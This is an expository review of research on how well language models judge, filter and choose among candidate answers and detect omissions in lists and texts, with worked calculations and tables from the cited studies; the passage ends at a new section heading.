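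## Language models choosing among answers they are given

Researchers can avoid the bias of memorable cases by giving a language model thousands of questions with known answers and counting every failure. They can also have the same model both produce answers and judge them. In the tests below, the candidate answers already exist, so the model's task is closest to comparison. Models usually do better with candidates than without them. The advantage can exceed 30 percentage points, but sometimes candidates make performance worse. Much of that variation comes from what researchers ask the model to judge and how they score its judgments.

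### Exam questions with and without choices

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave 12 models 2,576 medical exam questions, once with four answer choices and once without. Without choices, the models answered in free text, and a separate model decided whether each answer matched the official one. A human expert agreed with 49 of 50 of its verdicts. The models' average accuracy fell from 82.3% with choices to 50.9% without them. Every model lost at least about 24 points, and one lost 40.

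If a model recognizes the answer to some questions and guesses among four choices on the rest, a score of 82.3% means it recognizes the answer to about 76.4% of them. Lucky guesses then account for only about 6 of the 31 points between the two scores. In the two-step model, seeing the choices raises *g*, the chance that the right answer comes to mind, to 1. The two scores therefore imply that *g* was about 0.509/0.764, or 0.67, without the choices.

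The true figure may be higher, because the choices also indicate what kind of answer the examiner wants. Without them, a model asked for the best next step in treating a patient might name a sensible test that the examiner did not have in mind, and score nothing. Choices also let a model reach the right answer by ruling out the three wrong ones, without recognizing that it is right.

People also answer less accurately when they aren't given choices. In *It is Too Many Options*, Singh, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) rewrote multiple-choice medical questions as free-response questions and gave both versions to three older models and to people. Without choices, the models' accuracy fell by 39 points on average and the people's by 22.

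Singh and colleagues then hid the questions and left only the choices. GPT-4o still picked the correct answer 37% of the time, and the three models together did somewhat better than chance. A list of choices can therefore contain clues to the answer. Some models may also have memorized test questions, since Nananukul and Kejriwal found that the best models could reconstruct about a quarter of the hidden questions from the choices alone. But most of each model's correct answers were to questions it could not reconstruct, so memorization explains only part of the scores.

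Removing the answer choices lowers accuracy less when a model can look things up. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), six chatbots answered 150 questions about the news. They got 87% right with five choices and about 70% without them. The models whose accuracy fell least seemed to be those that retrieved information specific enough to answer without the choices.

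Judging is easier in all these tests than it is for a reviewer, because the choices are known to include exactly one right answer. In a fairer test, the model judges answers that may all be wrong.

### The generation-verification gap

Early studies of models judging their own work had mixed results. In 2022 Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries, and the critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. According to *Hard2Verify* (2025), several groups, including Huang and colleagues in 2023, showed that models had difficulty correcting their own mistakes in hard reasoning problems. But to correct a mistake, a model must both notice it and produce something better, so a failure to correct doesn't reveal which step went wrong. Researchers have since begun to measure judging separately. Developers also now train models to reason at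 length before answering, and many models check their work along the way.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, define the *generation-verification gap* as the improvement in a model's answers when a grader filters them. With the letters changed to avoid a clash with *g* and *f* above, their formula is

gap(*G*, *V*) = *J*(*G*[*w*(*û*<sub>V</sub>)]) − *J*(*G*)

- *G* is the generator, the model that writes the answers.
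- *V* is the verifier, the model that grades them. It may be the same model.
- *J*(*G*) is the average score of the generator's answers. If answers are simply right or wrong, this is its accuracy with a single attempt.
- *û*<sub>V</sub> is the grade that *V* gives an answer. It stands in for the true score, which *V* can't see.
- *w* turns the grade into a weight. In the simplest case, an accepted answer gets 1 and a rejected answer gets 0.
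- *G*[*w*(*û*<sub>V</sub>)] is the generator's output after this weighting, which in the simplest case means only the accepted answers.

The gap is then the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. Song and colleagues illustrate it with a question about how much a babysitter earns in 50 minutes at $12 an hour. The generator writes five answers, and three give the correct $10, so its accuracy is 60%. The verifier accepts two of the correct answers and one wrong one. Two-thirds of the accepted answers are correct, so the gap is 66.7 − 60 = 6.7 percentage points. Filtering raises accuracy here even though the verifier misjudges two of the five answers.

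A generator that is right 99% of the time can improve by at most one percentage point, however good the verifier is. Song and colleagues therefore also use a *relative gap*, which divides the improvement by the distance to a perfect score. In the babysitting example, the relative gap is 6.7/40, or about 17%.

Despite its name, the gap doesn't subtract a model's skill at generating from its skill at verifying. A verifier that accepts everything is right 90% of the time about a generator that is right 90% of the time, but its gap is zero because it filters nothing out. What matters is whether it treats right and wrong answers differently. Let *p* be the generator's accuracy, *t* the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts and *m* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

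accuracy of accepted answers = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*m*)

This is greater than *p* whenever *t* is greater than *m*. If *m* is greater, the filter leaves a worse set of answers than no filter.

Song and colleagues used the measure to test whether models benefit when a task is easy to check in theory. Checking a completed Sudoku only requires looking at its rows, columns and blocks, while the time needed to solve one is thought to grow exponentially with the puzzle's size. On 288 small Sudoku puzzles, the largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), solved 8.8% unaided. Having it filter its own answers raised this by 17 percentage points, nearly tripling it. The three smaller models in the family gained nothing, apparently because they couldn't do even this simple check reliably.

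Trivia questions gave the opposite result. The gap was below one point for all four models, although the largest answered 41% of the questions correctly. Song and colleagues suggest that a model has either learned a fact or not, and needs the same knowledge to confirm an answer as to give it.

### When a grader helps and when it does harm

The values of *t* and *m* depend on different things. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models answer 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about text. Each model then judged whether answers from all 15 were correct or incorrect, without seeing an answer key.

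The difficulty of a problem mainly affected *t*. On harder problems, graders more often rejected correct answers, while their success at catching wrong answers showed no clear trend. The individual cases that Zhou and colleagues examined suggest that this happens because graders often work out their own solution and compare it with the one they are judging, and on a hard problem their own solution is likely to be wrong. If so, judging a supplied answer still partly involves generating one.

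The strength of the generator mainly affected *m*. Qwen2.5-72B, a large model, caught 68% of the wrong mathematical answers written by a fairly weak model but only 17% of those written by a strong one. Weak models contradict themselves, and a grader can notice the contradictions. A strong model that overlooks a case early on will reason consistently afterward, so its wrong solution reads like a correct one.

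The formula shows how much this matters. Suppose half the answers are correct and the grader accepts 90% of those. If it catches 68% of the wrong answers, 74% of the answers it accepts are correct. If it catches only 17%, 52% are correct, barely more than the 50% without a grader. The 68% and 17% come from the study, but the 50% and 90% are invented and held fixed so that only the generator's errors vary.

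A better grader helps most with problems of medium difficulty, where judging improved steadily with the grader's ability to solve problems. On hard mathematics, the average of the two success rates levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the generator was strong, GPT-4o was barely more useful as a filter than a much smaller model. A stronger grader therefore adds least on careful, consistent answers to hard problems, which are the answers a reviewer would most like help with.

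Song and colleagues also paired generators and verifiers of different sizes on grade-school math problems. Accuracy rose by 25 points when a 72-billion-parameter model filtered the answers of a half-billion-parameter model, but fell by 4 points when the smaller model filtered the larger one's answers.

For that to happen, the small model must have accepted the large one's wrong answers more readily than its correct ones. This would happen if the small model often makes a certain mistake and accepts solutions containing the same mistake. Similarly, a friend convinced trains are always slower than planes would approve of the traveller's flight, but would have talked her out of the night train if she had chosen it. Letting him overrule her would make her trips longer on average, even if he judged many of them correctly.

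### Judging one's own answers

A model that judges its own answers probably applies the same standard it used to produce them. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) used 37 models and nine sets of problems to compare how well models judge their own answers, those of other models in their family (from the same developer and with similar training), and those of models from other families. Its measure, *verifier gain*, is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all the answers, as in the formula above.

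Gains were smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when they judged answers from other model families. Better problem solvers were more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Across families, graders accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the generator's. A grader that shares the generator's mistakes is likely to miss them. However, some of the effect may come from the strength of the generator, if the most similar pairs were also pairs of strong models whose errors are hard for any grader to spot.

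*Hard2Verify*, which tests how well models check advanced mathematics step by step, shows how difficult it is to tell whether a model favors its own answers or just makes errors that are hard to spot. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions, compared with 85% in GPT-5's, and caught errors least often in its own work. But GPT-5 also caught errors least often in Gemini's work, so Gemini's mistakes may simply be harder to spot.

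Lu and colleagues' results seem to contradict the finding by Song and colleagues that the relative gap in self-judging grows with the computing power used to train a model. In Lu's data, older models gained more from judging themselves than the newest ones, which gained almost nothing. Song had tested older models that had not gone through the final stages of training, in which developers teach models to follow instructions and to reason.

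Lu and colleagues think that a second check finds little in the newer models' answers because these models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the answers from one new model family and 73% from another, compared with 1–2% for two older families. But such a phrase doesn't show that a check took place or worked. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* that later analyses suggest most such checks have little effect on the final answer. The newer models' remaining errors may instead be of kinds that they can't detect.

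Song's repeated-training experiment fits either account. The researchers had a model grade its own answers, trained it on the ones it accepted, and repeated the process. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. Later versions were more often right on a single attempt, but less likely to produce at least one correct answer in many attempts. This may be because the model had rejected unusual correct answers along with the mistakes. A grader that does this would also discourage the unconventional options that a reviewer most needs to notice.

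Chen and colleagues tested whether learning to solve problems makes a model better at judging solutions. They trained models of three sizes on mathematics in two ways, rewarding them either for correct answers or for correct verdicts on their own answers. The table gives the models' accuracy at judging solutions written by a different model.

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
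|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues' conclusion that training in solving doesn't improve judging holds for the two smaller models but not for the largest, whose judging improved nearly as much from training in solving as from training in judging. Training in judging improved solving more consistently. Models trained only to judge solved about as many problems as models trained to solve. The smallest solved 21.7% after training in judging and 20.2% after training in solving, and the largest solved 38.4% and 38.9%. This makes sense if judging an answer often requires solving the problem.

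Filtering can also improve training. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), a small model wrote eight answers to each problem, filtered them by checking them repeatedly, and trained on those that remained. Its score on a mathematics competition rose by 10 points. A model's judgments of its own answers can therefore be useful for training, at least for a time, even when they are too lenient to rely on individually.

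### Choosing one answer out of eight

In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain had two recent models write eight answers to each of 86 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition with whole-number answers, and then choose one. GPT-5.4-mini wrote at least one correct answer for 54.7% of the problems but chose a correct answer for only 41.9%. Jain calls this drop a cliff and calculates that the model recovered 36% of its headroom.

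Taking headroom to mean the difference between 54.7% and the model's accuracy with a single answer, *p*, we can work out what *p* must have been:

(41.9 − *p*) / (54.7 − *p*) = 0.36
41.9 − *p* = 19.7 − 0.36*p*
22.2 = 0.64*p*
*p* ≈ 34.7

So the model would have been right on about 34.7% of the problems with one attempt, and choosing among eight raised this by 7.2 points. Its generation-verification gap was therefore positive by Song's definition. The cliff is how far the model's performance fell below that of the best possible choice, and the gap is how far it rose above that of a random choice.

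At least one of the eight answers was correct on 47 of the 86 problems, and the model chose a correct one on 36 of those (77%). Choosing at random would have succeeded on about 30 (63%). Better judging could have gained the model at most 11 more problems. The other 39 required better generation, because none of their eight answers was correct.

Jain also tried outside graders. A stronger model from another family did 3.5 points better than self-selection, and a weaker one did 2.3 points worse. With only 86 problems, those are differences of three problems and two problems. The results agree with Song's much larger experiment but would be weak evidence alone. Jain also reports that the stronger of the two generators had the larger cliff, but two generators are too few to establish a trend.

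Choosing the most common answer didn't help either. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that the most common answer was right more often than a single answer on three sets of problems. This method works when a model's correct answers agree and its mistakes are scattered. But on Jain's problems the model's answers varied widely, and a correct answer that appears once in eight attempts can't win a vote, so it can be chosen only if a grader recognizes it.

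How researchers ask for a judgment also affects how well a model chooses. In *V1* (2026), a model compares its own answers in pairs, as in a tournament, instead of grading each one separately. This improved the final choice by up to 10 points. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) ask for finer grades, repeat the grading and divide it into separate criteria. Low scores in earlier studies may therefore partly reflect how the researchers asked. But pairwise comparison requires a second answer, which the reviewer of a single decision doesn't have until someone proposes one.

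### Facts that a model can confirm but not produce

Song's trivia result suggests that models are no better at recognizing facts than at recalling them, but Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found a large advantage for recognition. They invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease, and trained eight models on sentences that stated them. At regular intervals they asked each model to supply the missing name, confirm the correct name and reject a false one.

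The models learned to judge the names before they could produce them. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the names collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly. This resembles the difference between recall and recognition in people.

The models also made mistakes when recognizing answers. After Davidson and colleagues trained them on a changed version of a fact, the models gave only the new answer to an open question. But when asked about each answer, they confirmed both the new one and the old one, because they had not been told in training that the old one was now false.

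The researchers then tested commercial models on real facts. GPT 5.4 gave the correct score half the time when asked about a professional basketball game from around 2013. When shown a score, it accepted the correct one 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. Yes-or-no questions are easier to guess, but the model still did better on them after correcting for guessing. If it can reliably tell correct scores from false ones for some share of the games and guesses on the rest, that share equals the rate at which it accepts correct scores minus the rate at which it accepts false ones. This gives 80% − 12% = 68%, compared with 50% for producing the score.

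Suppose two people disagree about the score, one of them is right, and they ask the model about each claim separately. If the two verdicts are independent, the model accepts only the correct claim 0.80 × 0.88 = 70% of the time and only the wrong claim 0.20 × 0.12 = 2.4% of the time. Otherwise it accepts both or neither. A single "yes" is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and asking about both claims shows when the model fails to distinguish between them.

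The conflict with Song's result probably has two causes, though nobody has tested them side by side. The first is where the wrong answers came from. Song's models judged their own mistakes, which had been plausible enough for them to generate, while Davidson's judged false answers that the researchers supplied. More tempting false answers mislead models more often. In a test on pop charts, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 rejected a random song from the top ten more often than a song that had held the stated position a week earlier or later.

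The second cause is how well a model has learned the facts. Davidson and colleagues found the advantage only for facts that a model had partly learned, not for those it had barely learned, such as old lottery numbers, or had learned well, such as recent stock prices. A broad set of trivia questions may contain too few partly learned facts to affect the average.

### Task, measure and baseline

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reaches the most negative conclusion, that models are often less accurate at judging solutions than at solving the same problems. This held for multiple-choice reasoning, programming and multi-step problems. The models accepted correct solutions more reliably than they rejected wrong ones, and they often missed a small error in an otherwise correct solution. They judged more accurately when given a rubric, a written list of what to check.

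This is surprising for problems with a single short answer. A grader could solve such a problem itself and accept only a matching answer. Its verdict would be right whenever its own answer was right, so it would judge at least as accurately as it solves. If it judges less accurately than it solves, that suggests it doesn't work the problem out independently, but follows the written solution and makes the same mistake.

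The studies compare judging with different things:

| Study | What the model judges | What the researchers compare | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Mostly its own answers | Accepted answers with all answers | A gain in mathematics for larger models, almost none in trivia |
| Lu and colleagues | Its own and other models' answers | Accepted answers with all answers | Little gain on its own answers, more on other families' |
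| Jain | Eight of its own answers | The chosen answer with the best available | 41.9% compared with 54.7% |
| Davidson and colleagues | True and false claims from the researchers | Correct verdicts with correct answers | 84% compared with 50% on basketball scores |
| *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* | Proposed solutions | Correct verdicts with correct answers | Judging often less accurate |

One model could produce several of these results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it solves 80% of problems, accepts 95% of correct answers and accepts 60% of wrong ones. On a test with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, it judges 67.5% correctly, so it is worse at judging than at solving. But when it judges its own answers, 86% of those it accepts are correct, so filtering raises accuracy by 6 points. If at least one of eight answers is correct on 95% of the problems, the model also chooses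 correct answers much less often than it could.

The second of these numbers is the one to use when deciding whether to add a reviewer, because the alternative is to accept every answer. Anyone relying on the reviewer's approval needs to know how many wrong answers the reviewer approves, which is 60% in this example. The 80% the model solves matters if the reviewer could do the work instead.

Gains also vary by task. Lu and colleagues found larger gains in mathematics and logic puzzles than in questions about science, society or common knowledge, where a grader needs much the same knowledge as the person answering. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives examples in which checking an answer is no faster than producing one. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as long as adding them, and checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing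 that people eat only bison and broccoli takes a moment, but finding out whether the diet is any good takes years. Many of the alternatives a reviewer might raise, such as another treatment or business strategy, are also quick to propose and slow to test.

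## Language models looking for what is missing from a list

In most of the tests so far, the model only had to judge an answer it was given. Someone reviewing a decision may also have to notice that an answer is missing. To test this in models, researchers need cases where they know the complete answer, such as lists and texts, so that they can tell a real omission from an imagined one. When models reviewed answer keys that researchers had altered, most caught far more of the added entries than of the deleted ones. Models also overlooked lines missing from a poem even when they had the full poem for comparison. Giving models time to reason removes much of the difficulty when they can check every candidate in turn, but someone reviewing a decision seldom has all the candidates.

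### Judging members and listing them

Developers increasingly ask language models to write the standards that other work must meet, such as answer keys and tests for code. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models can write a standard as well as they can apply one. This team is different from the one that trained models to judge their own answers. In the experiments, each question has a set of acceptable answers. A model *judges membership* when it says whether a given candidate belongs to the set, and it *lists* the set when it writes out every member. Judging resembles comparison, because someone else supplies the candidate. Listing is closer to generation, and the model must also decide when to stop.

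The *F1 score* measures how closely a list matches the true set. It runs from 0 to 1, and it falls both when a list leaves out members and when it includes things that don't belong:

F1 = 2 × correct entries / (entries listed + true members)

Suppose a model is given 15 words, five of which contain a double letter: "apple", "bottle", "coffee", "letter" and "summer". It lists "coffee", "letter", "summer" and "winter". Three of its four entries are correct, so it scores 2 × 3 / (4 + 5), or 0.67. If the researchers ask about each word separately, and it answers "yes" for four of the five and for "winter", its judging score is 2 × 4 / (5 + 5), or 0.8.

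Chen and colleagues used four kinds of task:

- Word lists: the model sees 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter", and lists the words that fit.
- Numbers: the model does the same with whole numbers and rules such as "divisible by 3".
- Code tests: the model reads a description of a program and writes tests for it. Nobody could list every correct program, so the researchers ran the tests on a pool of programs and treated those that passed as the model's list.
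- Synonyms: the model lists every word that can express a given meaning. The correct answers come from WordNet, a large database of English words.

The largest model in the main series, Qwen2.5-72B, judged better than it listed in all four:

| Task | Judging (F1) | Listing (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Word lists | 0.769 | 0.483 |
| Numbers | 1.000 | 0.787 |
| Code tests | 0.895 | 0.586 |
| Synonyms | 0.786 | 0.191 |

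The three smaller Qwen2.5 models were also better at judging than at listing. On word lists, the gap narrowed only slightly with size, from 0.34 for the smallest model, which has 3 billion parameters, to 0.29 for the largest, which is 24 times as large. Models from other developers also had gaps, though one Mistral model's was only 0.04.

The synonym scores look worst, but they are also the least reliable because WordNet omits many synonyms. For "something that serves as a model or a basis for making copies", it lists only "archetype", "original" and "pilot". One Qwen model left out "pilot", but it also lost marks for giving "prototype" and "model", which many readers would accept. Chen and colleagues therefore base their main comparison on the words and numbers, where a rule determines whether each answer is correct.

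When a language model writes code tests, it can exclude correct programs by making mistakes in the tests rather than by failing to think of those programs. Qwen2.5-72B's tests accepted only 42% of the correct programs in the pool. Of the test suites written by a smaller Qwen model, 70% ran properly but rejected the official solution, usually because the model had worked out a wrong result or invented a requirement. In one case, its tests demanded an error for badly formed input, which the description never mentioned.

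The word lists and numbers have reliable answers, but they don't test whether a model can generate a candidate, because it can see every candidate. Chen and colleagues also had Qwen2.5-72B write "yes" or "no" beside all 15 words in a single answer. Its score rose from 0.483 to 0.714, close to the 0.718 it got when they asked about each word separately and scored the answers as a list. So the large model could handle 15 words at once when it had to judge each one. Smaller models improved less.

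### Reviewing a finished list

A reviewer starts with another person's finished work. Chen and colleagues gave language models proposed answer keys to 240 synonym questions and told them to name any words that should be removed or added. Each key came in three versions: one complete, one with two wrong words added, and one with two correct words deleted.

| Reviewer | Added words caught | Deleted words restored | Needless additions per complete key |
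|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The two smaller models caught the added words 71–86% of the time but restored the deleted ones only 10–15% of the time. They did add words, about one to every complete key, but they seldom found the missing ones. The largest model restored more than a third of the deleted words, but it also added five or six words to keys that needed none.

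Chen and colleagues then had a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, review both synonym keys and word lists. For the word lists it saw the rule and all 15 candidates, so it could find an omission just by reading down the list. The difference between the two kinds of error shrank a great deal. But GPT-5.1 also edited most of the keys that had nothing wrong with them, so Chen and colleagues subtracted the rate of those false alarms:

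| Task | Planted error | Caught | Same kind of edit to a correct key | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word lists | Wrong word added | 94% | 64% | +30 |
| Word lists | Right word deleted | 64% | 54% | +9 |
| Synonyms | Wrong word added | 86% | 65% | +20 |
| Synonyms | Right word deleted | 57% | 84% | −27 |

After the correction, GPT-5.1 still does better on added words than on deleted ones. The 9-point difference for deleted words on the word lists is too small to distinguish from zero.

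The correction is harsher than it looks, however, because GPT-5.1 gets credit only for restoring a word that the researchers deleted, while any addition to a complete key counts against it. A fair test of whether it can tell that something is missing would compare how often it adds anything to incomplete keys with how often it adds anything to complete ones. Chen and colleagues don't give the first figure, but it must lie between the share of incomplete keys it restored and 100%. On word lists, the difference could therefore be anywhere from 9 to 46 percentage points. The same reasoning gives 30 to 36 points for its removals, so the word-list results don't show which kind of error it detects better.

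On synonyms, the model added words to 84% of the complete keys, so its additions could separate the two groups by at most 16 points, less than the 20-point minimum for its removals. This supports the asymmetry, but some of the added words may have been real synonyms that WordNet lacks.

Chen and colleagues also list kinds of help they didn't test that might shrink the asymmetry further, such as telling a reviewer how many members the set has, giving it a checklist of categories, or combining its findings with those of other reviewers.

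### Why checking entries can't prove a list complete

Chen and colleagues also give a logical argument, which applies to people as much as to models. Suppose a reviewer can ask a perfect judge whether any candidate he can name belongs on the list. He can ask about every entry, so he will find every wrong one. To find an omission, he has to name something that isn't on the list. Unless he names every possible candidate, there is at least one he hasn't asked about. The answers he has received would be the same whether or not that candidate belongs, so he can't know that the list is complete.

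Suppose the traveller's friend can phone a clerk who always knows whether a journey takes less than 14 hours. The friend asks about six flights and two buses and hears "no" eight times. The clerk would have given the same eight answers if the night train didn't exist. To be sure the traveller missed nothing, the friend would have to name every other way to make the journey, which is the listing task he hoped to avoid.

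Chen and colleagues acknowledge most of the argument's limits. It shows that the reviewer can't be certain, but he may still be right most of the time. It also assumes that he has no outside evidence about the size or coverage of the set. If he knows the set has ten members and the list has nine, he knows something is missing, as in the birthday example, but he still can't complete the list without finding the tenth. The argument also doesn't apply when the reviewer can ask about everything. GPT-5.1 could have checked each of the 15 words it was given against the rule, so the argument doesn't explain its mistakes there.

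### Writing the rule and taking time to reason

Other experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that the models could work out how to solve the word lists. Three Qwen models scored between 0.98 and 1.00 when they wrote the rule as a short program and a computer applied it to the 15 words. The smallest of them had scored 0.26 when it wrote the list itself and 0.60 when it judged the words one at a time.

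This is strong evidence that the models understood what belonged in the set. But the prompt had stated the rule, so they only had to translate it into code, and the computer had the words to apply it to. The traveller's friend could just as easily write the rule "any journey under 14 hours". Even though that rule is correct, the computer would find the night train only if its timetable included trains as well as flights.

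Reasoning before answering helped almost as much. GPT-5.1's score for listing words rose from 0.673 without reasoning to 0.976 with a low reasoning setting, and its gap between judging and listing fell from 0.259 to 0.008, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gap for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 0.080 to 0.035. A model that reasons can go through the words one by one before it gives its list. The large gaps on word lists therefore apply to models that have to answer immediately.

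The same two models also wrote code tests for 80 problems. In this task, a model has no list to go through and must work out from a description what a correct program would do. Reasoning raised the score of Opus 4.8's tests from 0.650 to 0.864 and cut its gap from 0.274 to 0.096. The score of GPT-5.1's tests fell from 0.558 to 0.477 with reasoning, though a drop of that size could be chance. Chen and colleagues didn't repeat the synonym task with reasoning, even though that task comes closest to thinking of an option that nobody has mentioned.

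To improve the lists, a model wrote ten for each question and then judged every entry in the combined pool. Even these pools contained at most 55% of the correct answers. The model was also poor at removing its own wrong suggestions, so the final lists were no better overall than those from a single attempt. This agrees with the earlier finding that models gain least from judging their own answers.

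An outside check worked much better. Chen and colleagues ran each set of code tests on one program known to be correct and discarded the tests that rejected it. The share of correct programs that the Qwen models' tests rejected fell from 58–81% to about 5% or less, although only 20–39% of the test suites survived. The check also requires a correct program, and Chen and colleagues note that on a real task, obtaining one may be the whole problem.

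### Answer keys for school tests

Chen and colleagues first noticed the problem in a system they ran, in which ten language models wrote 43,227 questions for school tests. Each fill-in-the-blank question needed an answer key listing every acceptable answer. A commercial evaluator graded the results. Among the questions it failed because of the answer key, 316 keys were missing answers and 33 had wrong ones.

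Before grading, the system put each answer key through several rounds of critical review. With each round, the keys contained fewer wrong answers but were missing more correct ones. This would be expected if reviewers delete entries they can challenge, sometimes including good ones, but rarely think of anything to add.

The grading is too unreliable to establish how common omissions are. When the evaluator regraded the same fill-in questions, it repeated only 25% of its "fail" verdicts but about 96% of its "pass" verdicts. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the roughly ten-to-one ratio as evidence only of which quantity is larger.

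Even the direction of the difference is open to doubt, because the evaluator had to find the omissions itself. If omissions are hard to find, it is odd that it reported nearly ten times as many of them as wrong answers. Perhaps the keys had far more omissions than it reported, or perhaps it flagged missing answers that the keys didn't need, as GPT-5.1 often did. The second explanation is hard to rule out because the evaluator failed to reproduce its own verdicts. As a small check, Chen and colleagues suggest having people classify 50 to 100 of the failures without seeing the evaluator's diagnosis.

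An incomplete answer key sometimes does little harm. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a small model to name a number that satisfied a rule, rewarding it whenever its number appeared in the key. Training with a key written by a language model, which contained about 93% of the right answers, raised the small model's accuracy from 88.8% to 95.3%. Training with a complete key raised it to 97.2%, and the complete key did better in all six pairs of runs. The small model needed only one acceptable number for each question, and the incomplete keys usually contained many.

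### Deleted lines and the attention explanation

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) makes omissions much easier to find by giving the model the complete original. In one part of the test, the model sees a poem and a student's recitation of it and has to say which lines the student missed. The other parts use number sequences and records of software changes. The researchers deleted about a tenth of the lines in each of 4,302 documents. A simple program that compared the two versions would get every answer right.

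None of the 14 models they tested came close to that. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned on, had an average F1 score of 71.2 out of 100. It scored 87.3 on poems, 95.4 on numbers and 30.9 on software. Models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suspect this is because a long gap lets a model copy out several lines in a row, while scattered single omissions keep interrupting it.

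Scores for newer models are scarce. In June 2026, the leaderboard on the website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still listed only the original 14 models. In *Croissant Tasks*, Benjelloun, Bianco and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent rebuild the test from a description to see whether agents can reproduce published experiments. They ran the rebuilt test on Claude 4 Sonnet, which scored about 99 on poems and 100 on numbers, so the 2025 results are a poor guide to how well later models handle poems and numbers. On software it scored 23 or 45, depending on which version of the test the agent had built, which suggests that software scores depend heavily on details of the test.

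Fu and colleagues also tested whether models could find inserted lines. Three models scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86 on software, far above their scores for deletions. But the inserted lines came from Harry Potter. A sentence about Hogwarts stands out in an old poem even to someone who has never read the original, while a poem with a line missing may still read naturally. Inserting other lines by the same poet would have been a fairer test.

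They explain the difference in terms of *attention*, the mechanism that most language models use to draw on earlier parts of a text. A unit called an attention head compares a *query*, which represents the information being sought, with a *key* for each available word, and takes in more information from the words whose keys match best. A deleted line leaves no words behind, so it has no keys to match. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) describes a related weakness of the standard design. The weights a head assigns to the words always add up to one, even when none of the words are relevant. A head searching a recitation for a missing line might therefore put its weight on a similar line instead of signaling that nothing matched.

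To test the idea, Fu and colleagues marked each gap with a placeholder, the words "missing line" in angle brackets. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9 to 83.3, GPT-4.1-mini's from 35.5 to 52.1 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1. These gains fit the explanation, since the placeholder gives the model something to attend to. But they don't confirm it, because the placeholder also shows how many gaps there are and where they are, which would help any reader, including one that doesn't use attention.

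Models with attention can also represent absence indirectly. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes a feature inside a model that certain words activate unless "twitter" also appears. If "twitter" is present, it draws attention away from those words and suppresses the feature, so an active feature indicates that "twitter" is absent. This works for a particular word that the model has learned to respond to, which is easier than noticing that an arbitrary line is missing. Still, together with Claude 4 Sonnet's scores on poems and numbers, it suggests that models with attention can detect some omissions, even though attention makes them harder to find.

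Placeholders are no use to someone reviewing a decision. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of omissions in clinical notes, points out that anyone who knew where to put the placeholder would already have found the gap. Reasoning is more practical, but the reasoning models typically wrote several times as much text as the document contained, perhaps because they were reconstructing it line by line. For the two models that Fu and colleagues tested with and without reasoning, it raised scores by only about 8%.

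### Missing members and missing options

In AbsenceBench and the word lists, the model can see everything that might be missing. The traveller's friend would be in that position if he had her notes and a complete timetable of flights, trains and buses. The experiments suggest that checking the timetable against her notes line by line, himself or with a computer, would be more reliable than glancing at both and naming what she had missed. Most reviewers have no such complete list. The synonym task is closer to their situation, because the model has to think of the missing word, just as people in the master-list experiments had to think of the missing objectives. But the task's answer key is unreliable, so these studies provide little evidence of how often a model can think of something it has not been shown.

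To matter in a decision, a missing option must also be better than the one chosen. "Coffee" contains a double letter whatever else is on the list, but a 12-hour bus journey matters only if the traveller has chosen something slower. Suppose there are 12 ways to reach her meeting. If she lists all of them except the night train, her list has an F1 score of 2 × 11 / (11 + 12), or 0.96, but she loses four hours. If she lists only five, including the train, her score is 0.59 and she can book the best journey. Her other options can't replace the train, whereas the small model that learned from an incomplete key could replace a missing number with any other correct one.

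Judging whether an option is better can also be much harder than judging whether an item belongs to a set. Qwen2.5-72B made no errors in deciding whether numbers fitted simple rules, but doctors whose own diagnoses were wrong rejected about a third of the correct diagnoses that a model offered them.

False alarms may also matter more when reviewing decisions, because sound decisions may be more common than complete lists. In the earlier example, 50 decisions in 1,000 missed a better option. If a reviewer objected to the sound decisions as often as GPT-5.1 added words to complete lists, fewer than one in ten of its objections would be correct, even if it caught all 50.

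## Model graders and omissions in clinical notes

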